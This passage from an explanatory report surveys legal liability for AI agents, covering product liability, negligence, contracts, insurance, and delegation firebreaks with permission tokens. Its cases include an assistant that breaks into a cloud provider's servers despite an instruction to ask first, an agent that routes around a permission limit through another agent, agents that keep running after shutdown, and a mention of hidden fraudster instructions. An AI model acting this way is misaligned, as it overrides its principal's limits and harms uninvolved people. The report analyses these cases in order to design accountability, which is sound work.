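- **Presumptions.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to disprove it.
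- **Several liable parties.** The maker of the product and the maker of a defective component can be jointly and severally liable.

These rules deal with several of the problems in tracing an error through a delegation chain, but they cover only certain losses. An individual can claim for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, or property and data used only for work, so it wouldn't help a café owner get back the cost of commercial ovens or a shopper get a refund.

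The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which dealt with fault-based claims and might have covered more kinds of loss. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive never took effect, so victims whose losses fall outside product liability still depend on each country's rules about proof.

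### A bill about hacking by agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this problem.

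According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the senators' bill would apply parts of an existing act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but didn't build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers.

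It is unclear whose recklessness would count. Software has no state of mind, so a court can't ask whether an agent knowingly ignored a risk. An earlier MeriTalk article, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, quotes Hawley as saying he wants users to be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which a court could judge more easily. Even then, the bill would not help a customer whose refund an agent refused, because it covers only hacking.

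Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for AI laws, but with a Republican president it isn't clear which could pass, or when.

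Two other proposals are easy to confuse with this one. One is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a July bill (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The other is a House Democrat's draft of 7 October, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### An assistant that breaks into a server to book a class

IMDA's paper, published in May 2026, examines how ordinary negligence law applies when an AI agent misbehaves. It reports discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their test case is an AI personal assistant that can operate a computer.

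Alice uses an assistant from Company Y, whose terms state that users remain responsible for what the assistant does. She lets it read a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, that contains her card details. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One evening she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance and the assistant can't open the document. The assistant recognises in its written reasoning that breaking into Z's servers is a high-impact action, but it goes ahead because Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. The break-in causes more downtime and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

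To get compensation, Z and its customers must first show that someone in the chain owed them a duty of care. Everyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might hurt outsiders, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties. Company Y had no dealings with Z, and a duty to everyone its agent might reach would extend to almost anyone. In favour of a duty, companies that sell agents at scale expect those agents to affect many strangers, and customers already expect these companies to fix security flaws.

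If each party owed a duty, the claimants would have to show that at least one of them failed to take reasonable care. The table lists what each party might have done.

| Party | What it could have done | What it can say in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed its weaknesses | It couldn't anticipate every use. |
| Supplier of the browser controls | blocked harmful websites | Its tool worked correctly. |
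| Company Y | tested the assistant and built in human approval | It warned Alice that the assistant might act unexpectedly. |
| Alice | watched the assistant all night | She told it to ask first. |

Much in the table depends on what counts as reasonable. Nobody has settled how many tests Company Y should run, or whether an ordinary user should have to watch a tool she bought to save time. Y's warning to Alice is also a weak defense against Z's customers, who never saw it.

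A negligence claim also generally requires that the defendant could foresee the type of harm, though not exactly how it would happen. In IMDA's example, a company's trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could foresee that bad trading would cause financial losses. It is harder to argue that using an agent to book classes creates a foreseeable risk of identity theft for strangers.

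Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies should expect unexpected behavior. Others found this too general, because a court has to identify a type of harm. The first argument has become harder for developers to resist since the Hugging Face attack, but Alice could still reasonably say she didn't expect her booking assistant to do anything similar.

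Finally, the claimants must show which failure caused the break-in. The assistant's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the assistant ignored the one she gave. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's request may all have contributed, and the companies Z would be suing hold most of the evidence.

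The group considered it possible that every party had taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would bear their own losses. Most members thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents, though they expected claimants to struggle with proof and cost. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise criticises the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. Those rules may apply perfectly well to agents and still leave the loss with the victims, so Alice's case doesn't show that they can't apply.

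### Contracts that pass the risk down

Companies can settle by contract who pays, without waiting for a court to decide. A developer can shift the risk to the vendor, who can shift it to the retailer. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

Business software contracts often protect the supplier in other ways. One clause may cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Another, an indemnity, may require the customer to reimburse the supplier if an outsider sues it. Suppose the retailer in the $90,000 café fire had bought all its recall checks from one vendor, for $1,000 a month.

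- If the café sues the retailer, the cap limits what the retailer can recover from the vendor to $12,000.
- If the café sues the vendor, the indemnity lets the vendor demand its money back from the retailer.

Either way, most of the loss ends up with the retailer. Neither clause stops the café from suing the vendor, because the café never agreed to either one. If the retailer goes bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the vendor bears the loss. Contracts can shift the final cost between the companies that sign them, but they can't determine whether an outsider has a claim or ensure that anyone can pay it.

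Contracts also don't usually give outsiders any rights. If Company Y had promised Alice that its assistant would never enter a system without permission, Z generally couldn't enforce that promise, because it wasn't a party to the contract.

Contracts can share risk more sensibly when both sides have some bargaining power. In one of IMDA's examples, agents buy goods for a company and a person reviews the purchases once a week, so the company negotiates a right to cancel within a week. Consumers can rarely negotiate, and IMDA's group worried that everyone in the chain would issue disclaimers until the user was left with all the risk. However, Singapore and other countries limit some disclaimers by law.

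FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some American banks hold customers responsible for giving outside agents access to their accounts. This is reasonable if the customer ignored a clear warning, but a customer can't judge whether an agent will resist a fraudster's hidden instructions, and the agent's vendor is better able to test that.

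### Strict liability for companies that use agents

The law could protect outsiders by making a company pay for the harm its AI agent causes, even if no one was careless. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people who use AI should be responsible when its risks lead to harm. They propose an objective standard, which could be negligence, strict liability or, for some work, the high level of care that a trustee owes. Such a rule could stop a company from reducing its liability by replacing a clerk with software.

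Under strict liability, careful companies pay less because they cause less harm. Some members of IMDA's group overlooked this when they objected that strict liability treats a company that tests its agents the same as one that doesn't. Suppose an agent saves a company $60,000 a year, and $40,000 of testing cuts the harm it causes outsiders from $100,000 to $30,000. Assume that skipping the tests counts as negligent, and that a negligent company pays for all the harm.

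| What the company does | Its gain under negligence | Its gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent without testing | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Uses the agent with testing | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Doesn't use the agent | $0 | $0 |

Testing saves the company money under both rules. Under negligence, the company then uses the agent, and outsiders bear the remaining $30,000 in harm. Under strict liability, it does not use the agent. This is the better result here, because testing and harm would together cost $70,000, while the agent would save only $60,000.

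A harder objection to strict liability is that nobody can estimate the harm in advance. An agent with internet access can affect thousands of strangers, and a small business may refuse to use one if a single error could ruin it. IMDA's group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or covering only people the agent affects directly. A cap would make the risk manageable, but victims of the largest accidents would receive the least compensation relative to their losses.

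### Liability for developers

Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to bear more liability. In September 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposes exempting AI labs from liability, FedScoop reports. Courts have begun to move in the same direction. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company.

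Unlike a toy car, though, a general-purpose model doesn't have a limited range of uses, so its developer may have no idea that a retailer is using it to decide refunds. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an event where panellists pointed out that the problem is worse with an open model that several people have modified. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might stop publishing such models or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

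But developers do control some behaviour that matters in almost every use, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to ask first. The failure in Alice's case was of this kind. No customer wants a booking assistant that breaks into servers, and Alice couldn't retrain hers. The developer and Company Y are better placed than she is to prevent such a break-in.

The refund workers are different, because their mistake depended on what one retailer meant by one phrase. It would make sense for developers and vendors to bear most of the liability when an agent does something no user would want, and for the business to bear it when the agent misapplies the business's own rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a related division, with different legal rules for cases in which a person uses AI as a simple tool, plans with it, or sees it drift away from the task. But a single failure can fit more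 than one description. A refund worker that guesses at an unclear rule has misapplied the retailer's policy, but every customer of the vendor would also want its tendency to guess fixed.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability is of little use if the company at fault can't pay. The panel that Keith describes also discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. That act requires the operator of a nuclear plant to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of other plants contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps their total liability.

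AI agents would be difficult to insure because many of them run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an agent's mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If one flaw affects all of them, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $100 million in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case.

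Nuclear insurers face a similar problem because accidents are rare and very expensive, so they share the risk through a pool. Insurers can also require tests before covering an AI agent, or charge more to cover untested agents.

However, insurance alone wouldn't compensate the victim of an accident that is nobody's fault, because a liability policy pays only when the policyholder is liable. If everyone in Alice's case took reasonable care, the insurers would owe Z nothing. To cover such accidents, compulsory insurance would have to be combined with strict liability or with a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) also calls for more research on combining approaches.

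### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

All these proposals assume that investigators can find a company behind the agent. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have tried to plan for cases where investigators can't. They classify agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls them, as medieval English law did with dogs and wolves (Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, 2026; Harvard Magazine).

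| | Has an accountable owner | Has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | *Pomeranian:* Air Canada's chatbot | *Fox:* an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **High risk** | *Pit bull:* a system that ranks emergency patients | *Wolf:* an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Under Weinstock's proposal, owners would pay for harm caused by Pomeranians and pit bulls, with stricter rules for pit bulls. Society would mostly tolerate foxes and keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Agents would carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. Weinstock also suggests treating untraceable agents somewhat like corporations so that victims could sue them. Industry insurance pools or government funds would help pay the claims.

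The operator of a dangerous agent could leave off the tag. Weinstock's scheme partly addresses this, because a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without one, which would protect the bank without anyone having to trace a rogue agent. The tag would help less against an agent that steals a valid one or breaks in.

Calling an agent ownerless is also risky, because somebody started it and somebody is probably paying for the computers it runs on. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf problem, but all those agents belonged to OpenAI, so they were closer to pit bulls whose owner had failed to keep them in. If the law gave agents a corporate status too readily, companies could blame an artificial person with no money.

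Weinstock replies that some agents may lose their connection to an owner. He imagines thousands of layers of agents delegating to one another, or an agent that keeps running long after anyone needs it. A compensation fund is better in those cases than a lawsuit with no defendant, but a court should first have to rule out the people who started the agent, supplied its computing power or profited from it.

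### The refund claims under present law

The customer who claimed 27 days after delivery can sue the retailer for breach of contract without any of the proposed laws. Unlike Moffatt, she would not have to prove carelessness. Her neighbour's refund would help her case because it shows that the retailer sometimes interprets the policy as she does.

The retailer could argue that the AI worker made its own decision. The reasoning in *Moffatt* goes against that argument, and in California AB 316 would prevent the retailer from using the worker's autonomy as a defence. The EU's directive wouldn't help her, because her loss is purely financial. She would have a discrimination claim only if she could link the refusal to something like her race or disability. A claim against the vendor or the developer would be much harder, since neither promised her anything.

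The retailer would then have trouble passing on its costs. Suppose the two workers counting from the order date wrongly refused 40 of the 60 claims that depended on the starting date, and each claim was worth $60. The retailer would have to pay those customers $2,400, but it owed them that money anyway, so the vendor's agents didn't cause that cost. If all 40 customers went to a tribunal and each won back a $125 fee, the retailer would lose another $5,000. It could try to recover this from the vendor, but a clause making the retailer solely responsible for the agents' mistakes would probably prevent that.

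Most of the 40 customers are unlikely to go to a tribunal over $60. If only ten complain and get their money, the retailer keeps $1,800 that belongs to the other 30. Those customers have the same rights, but they can't learn from their refusal letters that another worker would have paid them.

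## Fixing authority and liability before work is delegated

A standard contract clause made the retailer pay for its vendor's mistakes, whatever the job and whoever did it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more specific agreement, made before an agent delegates work, on what the next agent may do and who will pay if the work goes wrong.

### The liability firebreak

In a long delegation chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't reasonably check an agent several handovers away. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore write liability firebreaks into the contracts between the parties. An agent that reaches a firebreak has two options:

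1. It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user against other agents' mistakes.
2. It stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority.

An AI agent can't owe anyone money, so the first option is a promise by the company behind it. That company would have to decide in advance how much its agent may promise, for instance up to $50,000 per job.

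Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, but they don't say exactly where in a delegation chain to put them. Firebreaks would make sense just before any irreversible action and wherever work passes to another company, because the principal usually has no contract with that company.

### One loss under two rules

Their default rule, without a firebreak, is that liability follows the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C, so when C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B and B claims from C. B can't escape liability by blaming C. B also has to check C's work before using it, and A has to check both B's own work and the signed evidence that B checked C's.

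Suppose the retailer hires vendor A to move its customer records to a new system. A's agent delegates converting the records to vendor B's agent, which delegates removing duplicates to vendor C's agent. C's agent deletes thousands of genuine records, and restoring them costs the retailer $100,000.

Under the default rule, the retailer claims $100,000 from A, A claims it from B, and B claims it from C. Each claim depends on a separate contract and on whether the company it is made against can pay.

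A firebreak between A and B would require A to decide, before B's agent receives any records, whether to accept liability. If A accepts it, the retailer can later claim from A without finding out whose agent deleted what. If A doesn't, A's agent stops and tells the retailer that it wants to use B. The retailer can then refuse, ask for a different subcontractor, or let the work go ahead.

The retailer's first claim is against A under both rules, so the firebreak changes less than it may seem to. It forces a decision before the work starts, and it makes A's liability full and "non-transitive". Tomašev and colleagues don't explain what "non-transitive" means for A's claim against B. It might mean only that A can't send the retailer to B, in which case A can still recover its money from B later, or it might mean that A bears the loss permanently.

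The difference matters if A is poor. The table uses the second meaning and is based on three assumptions: the contracts have no caps, claims cost nothing to bring, and the retailer is A's only other creditor.

| | A has $500,000; B and C have $10,000 each | B has $500,000; A and C have $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims pass down the chain** | The retailer recovers $100,000. A bears $80,000, and B and C bear $10,000 each. | The retailer recovers $100,000. B bears $90,000 and C bears $10,000. |
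| **The loss stays with A** | The retailer recovers $100,000, all of it from A. | The retailer recovers $10,000 and bears the other $90,000. |

In the last column, A's claim against B is worth far more than everything else A owns. A firebreak that cancelled this claim would leave the retailer worse off than no firebreak, and would give B and C less reason to be careful. A firebreak should therefore let the retailer collect from A without releasing B and C from what they owe A.

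### What it costs to accept liability

A 1% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $1,000. A vendor that accepts liability for the job should charge about that much extra, or pay an insurer a premium of about $1,000 plus the insurer's costs.

A vendor with $10,000 and no insurance can't lose more than $10,000, so its expected loss from the same promise is 1% of that, or $100. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because winning a case against it brings in little money. Suppose a check that costs $400 cuts the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.2%.

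| | Vendor that can pay in full | Vendor with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting liability | $1,000 | $100 |
| Expected saving from the $400 check | $800 | $80 |
| Most the retailer can recover | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The poorer vendor can charge $900 less for the same promise, and it has no financial reason to do the check. The retailer's $900 saving is offset by a 1% chance of losing $90,000 that it can't recover, which is an expected loss of $900. If the vendor skips the check, the retailer's risk is also five times as high as it would be with the check.

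Software agents make this problem worse because they have no money and are easy to copy. A vendor could run each agent through a separate company with almost no assets, and each company could accept full liability without being able to pay. A promise at a firebreak should therefore count only if the company making it can show that it has the money or insurance to cover it. A compulsory insurance law could require this proof, but the retailer could also ask for it.

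### Deposits and insurance for a single job

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on the work pay a bond into escrow, where a neutral party or a program holds it. The bond is returned unless the client posts a matching bond to challenge the work within a fixed period. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.

Bonds suit small jobs better than large ones. In a sample bid by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 and posts a 50-cent bond. The same proportion of a $2,000 job would be $200, which would cover little of a $100,000 loss. A bond big enough to cover the loss would exclude most small vendors. It would also require the retailer, which has just lost its records, to find another $100,000 to challenge the work. If the retailer discovers the missing records after the challenge period ends, the vendor's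 reputation score falls but the retailer gets nothing from the bond.

Insurance for a single job avoids tying up so much money, but the insurer has to know how risky the job is. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs in a row without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 jobs. If the vendor replaces the model, the old record may no longer be a good guide to the risk. An insurer could probably price coverage for a common task such as sorting invoices, but it would have trouble with a one-off transfer of customer records.

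A firebreak could simplify insurance. Under the default rule, A, B and C may each insure against the same $100,000 loss, and their insurers may argue about who pays. If A accepts liability for everyone below it, the retailer needs only A's policy. A's insurer would still want to know which vendors A's agent can hire, and could limit the choice to those the insurer has approved.

### Narrowing permissions at each handover

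The retailer would rather keep its records than be paid for losing them. C's agent needed to identify duplicates, which it could have done without permission to delete anything.

Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens that carry limited permissions, based on existing designs called macaroons and biscuits. Here is how one might pass down the chain:

1. The retailer gives A's agent a token to read and change the customer records until Friday.
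2. A's agent adds a restriction before passing the token to B's agent, so that it works only on a copy of the records.
3. B's agent adds another restriction, so that C's agent can mark a record as a duplicate but not delete it.
4. When C's agent tries to do something, the records system checks the token and allows the action only if it meets every restriction.

The cryptography lets each holder add restrictions but not remove earlier ones. With this token, C's agent could still have marked the wrong records, but A or the retailer could have looked at the marks before anyone deleted anything.

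An agent may get around a restriction by asking another agent to carry out the action. C's agent might tell a maintenance agent to delete the marked records, and the maintenance agent might comply because it has permission to delete them and the request looks official. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking at each sensitive step that the principal has approved the action, instead of treating another agent's request as proof of approval.

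Permissions can also change during a job. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Its authority was genuine but out of date. They suggest that the agent confirm with its principal before committing, and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period.

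An agent's authority should end when its job does. If somebody shuts down an orchestrator, its worker agents may keep running with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every worker and that each worker have a time limit in case the shutdown doesn't reach it.

### Credentials, identifiers and spending limits

A company that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent needs to know who sent the agent and what they authorised it to do. A signed delegation credential records this. The retailer might sign a statement that A's agent may move its customer records until Friday, and B could check the signature before starting work. Reid and colleagues draw much of their advice on this subject from *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by South and others.

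The credential has to refer to a particular agent, so each agent also needs an identifier. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy, because several agents may share a design and model. The identifier should lead to a named person who is accountable for the agent. Otherwise, one person can use many agents to pose as many people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of almost 90 each. If those agents could review one another, a single owner could build an excellent reputation without doing any work.

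Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a principal signs a mandate, a payment credential that lets an agent spend up to a limit. Tomašev and colleagues think these mandates could help build firebreaks because they cap what an agent can lose by spending. But the mandates don't limit other kinds of harm, such as the $100,000 loss that C's agent caused without buying anything.

Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

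A credential shows that an agent has permission to do something, but very little about whether the agent will do it well. Similarly, a company credit card shows that an employee is allowed to buy a laptop, but the employee could still buy the wrong one. The refund workers could have had perfect credentials and still counted from the order date.

Credentials for past work come closer to measuring judgment. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a client sign a receipt when an agent completes a task, so the agent builds a track record. They acknowledge that an agent could earn a good track record by accepting only easy tasks. A signature also doesn't make a statement true. If B signs a report that C's work is fine, A knows B said so and can hold B responsible for the statement, but C may still have deleted the records.

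### What the protocols lacked

Agents from different companies need common technical rules to exchange any of this information. Tomašev and colleagues compared several protocols in February 2026.

| Protocol | What it does | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | connects a model to tools and data | rules on who may use a tool and how, finer limits such as read-only access, support for long delegation chains, and any treatment of liability or reputation |
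| A2A (Agent2Agent) | lets agents find one another and exchange tasks | checks on work that an agent marks as complete, a standard place for a chain of signatures, and a structured way to agree on scope, cost and liability beforehand |
| AP2 | lets agents make authorised payments | checks on the quality of the work, payment in stages or from escrow, and a way to take a payment back |

They also suggest adding a field to A2A tasks for the evidence that must come with the finished work, such as a signed record of test results. An agent that couldn't produce the evidence would have to turn the job down at the start. Another field, just as easy to add, could name the company that accepts liability and the maximum amount.

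Developers revise these protocols often, so particular gaps may close quickly. But new fields are of limited use if nobody trusts what agents write in them. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that the standards for signed credentials were mature, but no widely trusted organisation was issuing them to agents. They compare this with websites, which can get certificates that browsers accept from a free service called Let's Encrypt. They also warn that if the big vendors adopt different standards, their customers' agents may be unable to work together.

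### Who can put these measures in place

A company can't impose a firebreak on agents it has no power over. In their report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share.

| Tier | Who can act | What that means for authority and liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent | The organisation | It can set every permission and identifier itself. |
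| **Federated governance:** several organisations agree on common rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the group or a platform for the shared rules | The agreement can divide liability, and shared systems can check identities and keep signed records. |
| **Open environments:** nobody governs the whole | Each organisation for its own agents, and others only if they choose to join in | An organisation can limit its own agent but can't make a stranger's agent accept anything. |

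In the first tier, stopping to ask is the only useful half of the firebreak. If the retailer runs the orchestrator and all the workers, having the orchestrator accept liability for a worker only means the retailer promises to pay itself. If a vendor supplies the agents, the promise to pay belongs in the contract between the vendor and the retailer.

Firebreaks fit the second tier best. A marketplace can refuse to admit vendors that won't accept liability for their subcontractors. It can also hold vendors' deposits and settle disputes. Reid and colleagues compare such shared rules to the ones that let an airline fly from Sydney to Singapore under two regulators and two air traffic control systems. The aviation rules work partly because every airline has to follow them, but a marketplace that demanded costly guarantees could lose vendors to a less demanding one.

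In the third tier, even cancelling a credential is difficult because no central body can reach everyone who might rely on it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker. The retailer's agent can still stop and ask before it hands anything to an unknown agent, and the retailer can deny its own agent access to customer records.

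### Objections to firebreaks

Firebreaks and checks take time and money. On a $5 job, agreeing on a contract and verifying the result could easily cost more than the job is worth, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents should skip the full procedure for short, routine tasks. Delay could be a bigger problem on large jobs. If an agent makes 40 handovers and asks about each one, its principal will soon approve everything without reading it, which is also the danger of too much cognitive friction. The principal could avoid most of these questions by setting terms in advance. For example, the retailer might let A's agent use any subcontractor with $100,000 of insurance and ask to hear only about the others.

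Competition could undo these arrangements. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that compete on price and speed to skip expensive checks unless rules prevent it, and the vendor that can charge $900 less shows how strong that pressure could be. They also worry that safety will become a luxury and poorer users will rely on unchecked work. They propose mandatory checks for work such as payments and health data, and a minimum level of reliability for everyone. In an open environment, only the law could enforce these requirements.

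Liability may also end up with whoever is least able to refuse it. A large vendor could refuse liability at every firebreak, so that its agent always stops and asks the customer for approval. A small shop whose records are half transferred has little choice but to click "approve", and the vendor may then argue that the shop knowingly took the risk. Tomašev and colleagues don't say who bears the loss after a principal gives fresh authority. The contract should state that approving a subcontractor doesn't excuse the vendor's own mistakes. The approval request should also list the subcontractor, the largest likely loss and the insurance that covers it. Without those details, the request can easily make the customer a moral crumple zone.

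Firebreaks for AI agents are still only a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of them and describe their protocol changes as illustrations, not a definitive design. Solozobov expects accountability to suffer as delegation chains grow longer, which would make firebreaks more valuable, but he hasn't tested this prediction. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers have no common measures of accountability, so the results of any trials might be hard to compare.

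In a simple first trial, a marketplace could apply firebreaks to a random half of its jobs, then compare how often agents stopped, how often clients approved without opening the details, and how much of their losses clients recovered.

### What the measures would do for the refund claims

Before the 900 claims go out, the retailer and its vendor could agree on four things:

1. The vendor pays the extra costs, such as tribunal fees, when its workers misapply the policy. It shows that it has insurance for this.
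2. The workers can pay refunds but can't refuse them. They send each proposed refusal to the manager.
3. Each worker has its own identifier and a token that covers its 300 claims and expires on Friday.
4. Only the manager can decide what the policy means.

The second term is most likely to stop the wrong refusals, because it withholds permission for the step that harms customers. Suppose the workers propose 120 refusals, including the 40 wrong ones. At two minutes each, the manager needs four hours to read them. If she can see both dates for each claim, she has a good chance of noticing that some of these customers wrote less than 30 days after delivery. She could miss this if she is tired or sees only the workers' reasons.

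If the retailer left out that term, the other three would have mixed results.

| Failure | Would the other terms have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The policy doesn't say when the 30 days start. | No. Term 4 settles who can answer the question, but somebody has to ask it. |
| Two workers count from the order and one from delivery. | No. All three act within their permissions. Assumption records would be more likely to reveal the difference. |
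| A checking agent approves the wrong refusals. | No. Its signature would show only that it approved them. |
| The retailer can't tell which worker refused a customer. | Yes, if the records use the identifiers. |
| The retailer pays tribunal fees that the vendor's workers caused. | Yes, if the vendor or its insurer can pay. |
| A wrongly refused customer never complains. | No. The vendor owes nothing for a claim that nobody brings. |

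Accepting liability might still have prevented the problem by giving the vendor a reason to ask, much as a penalty default would. If the vendor expects a 10% chance of a misreading that costs $5,000 in fees, accepting liability costs it $500 on average, much more than emailing the retailer a question. But the vendor would still have to notice the ambiguity before it could ask.
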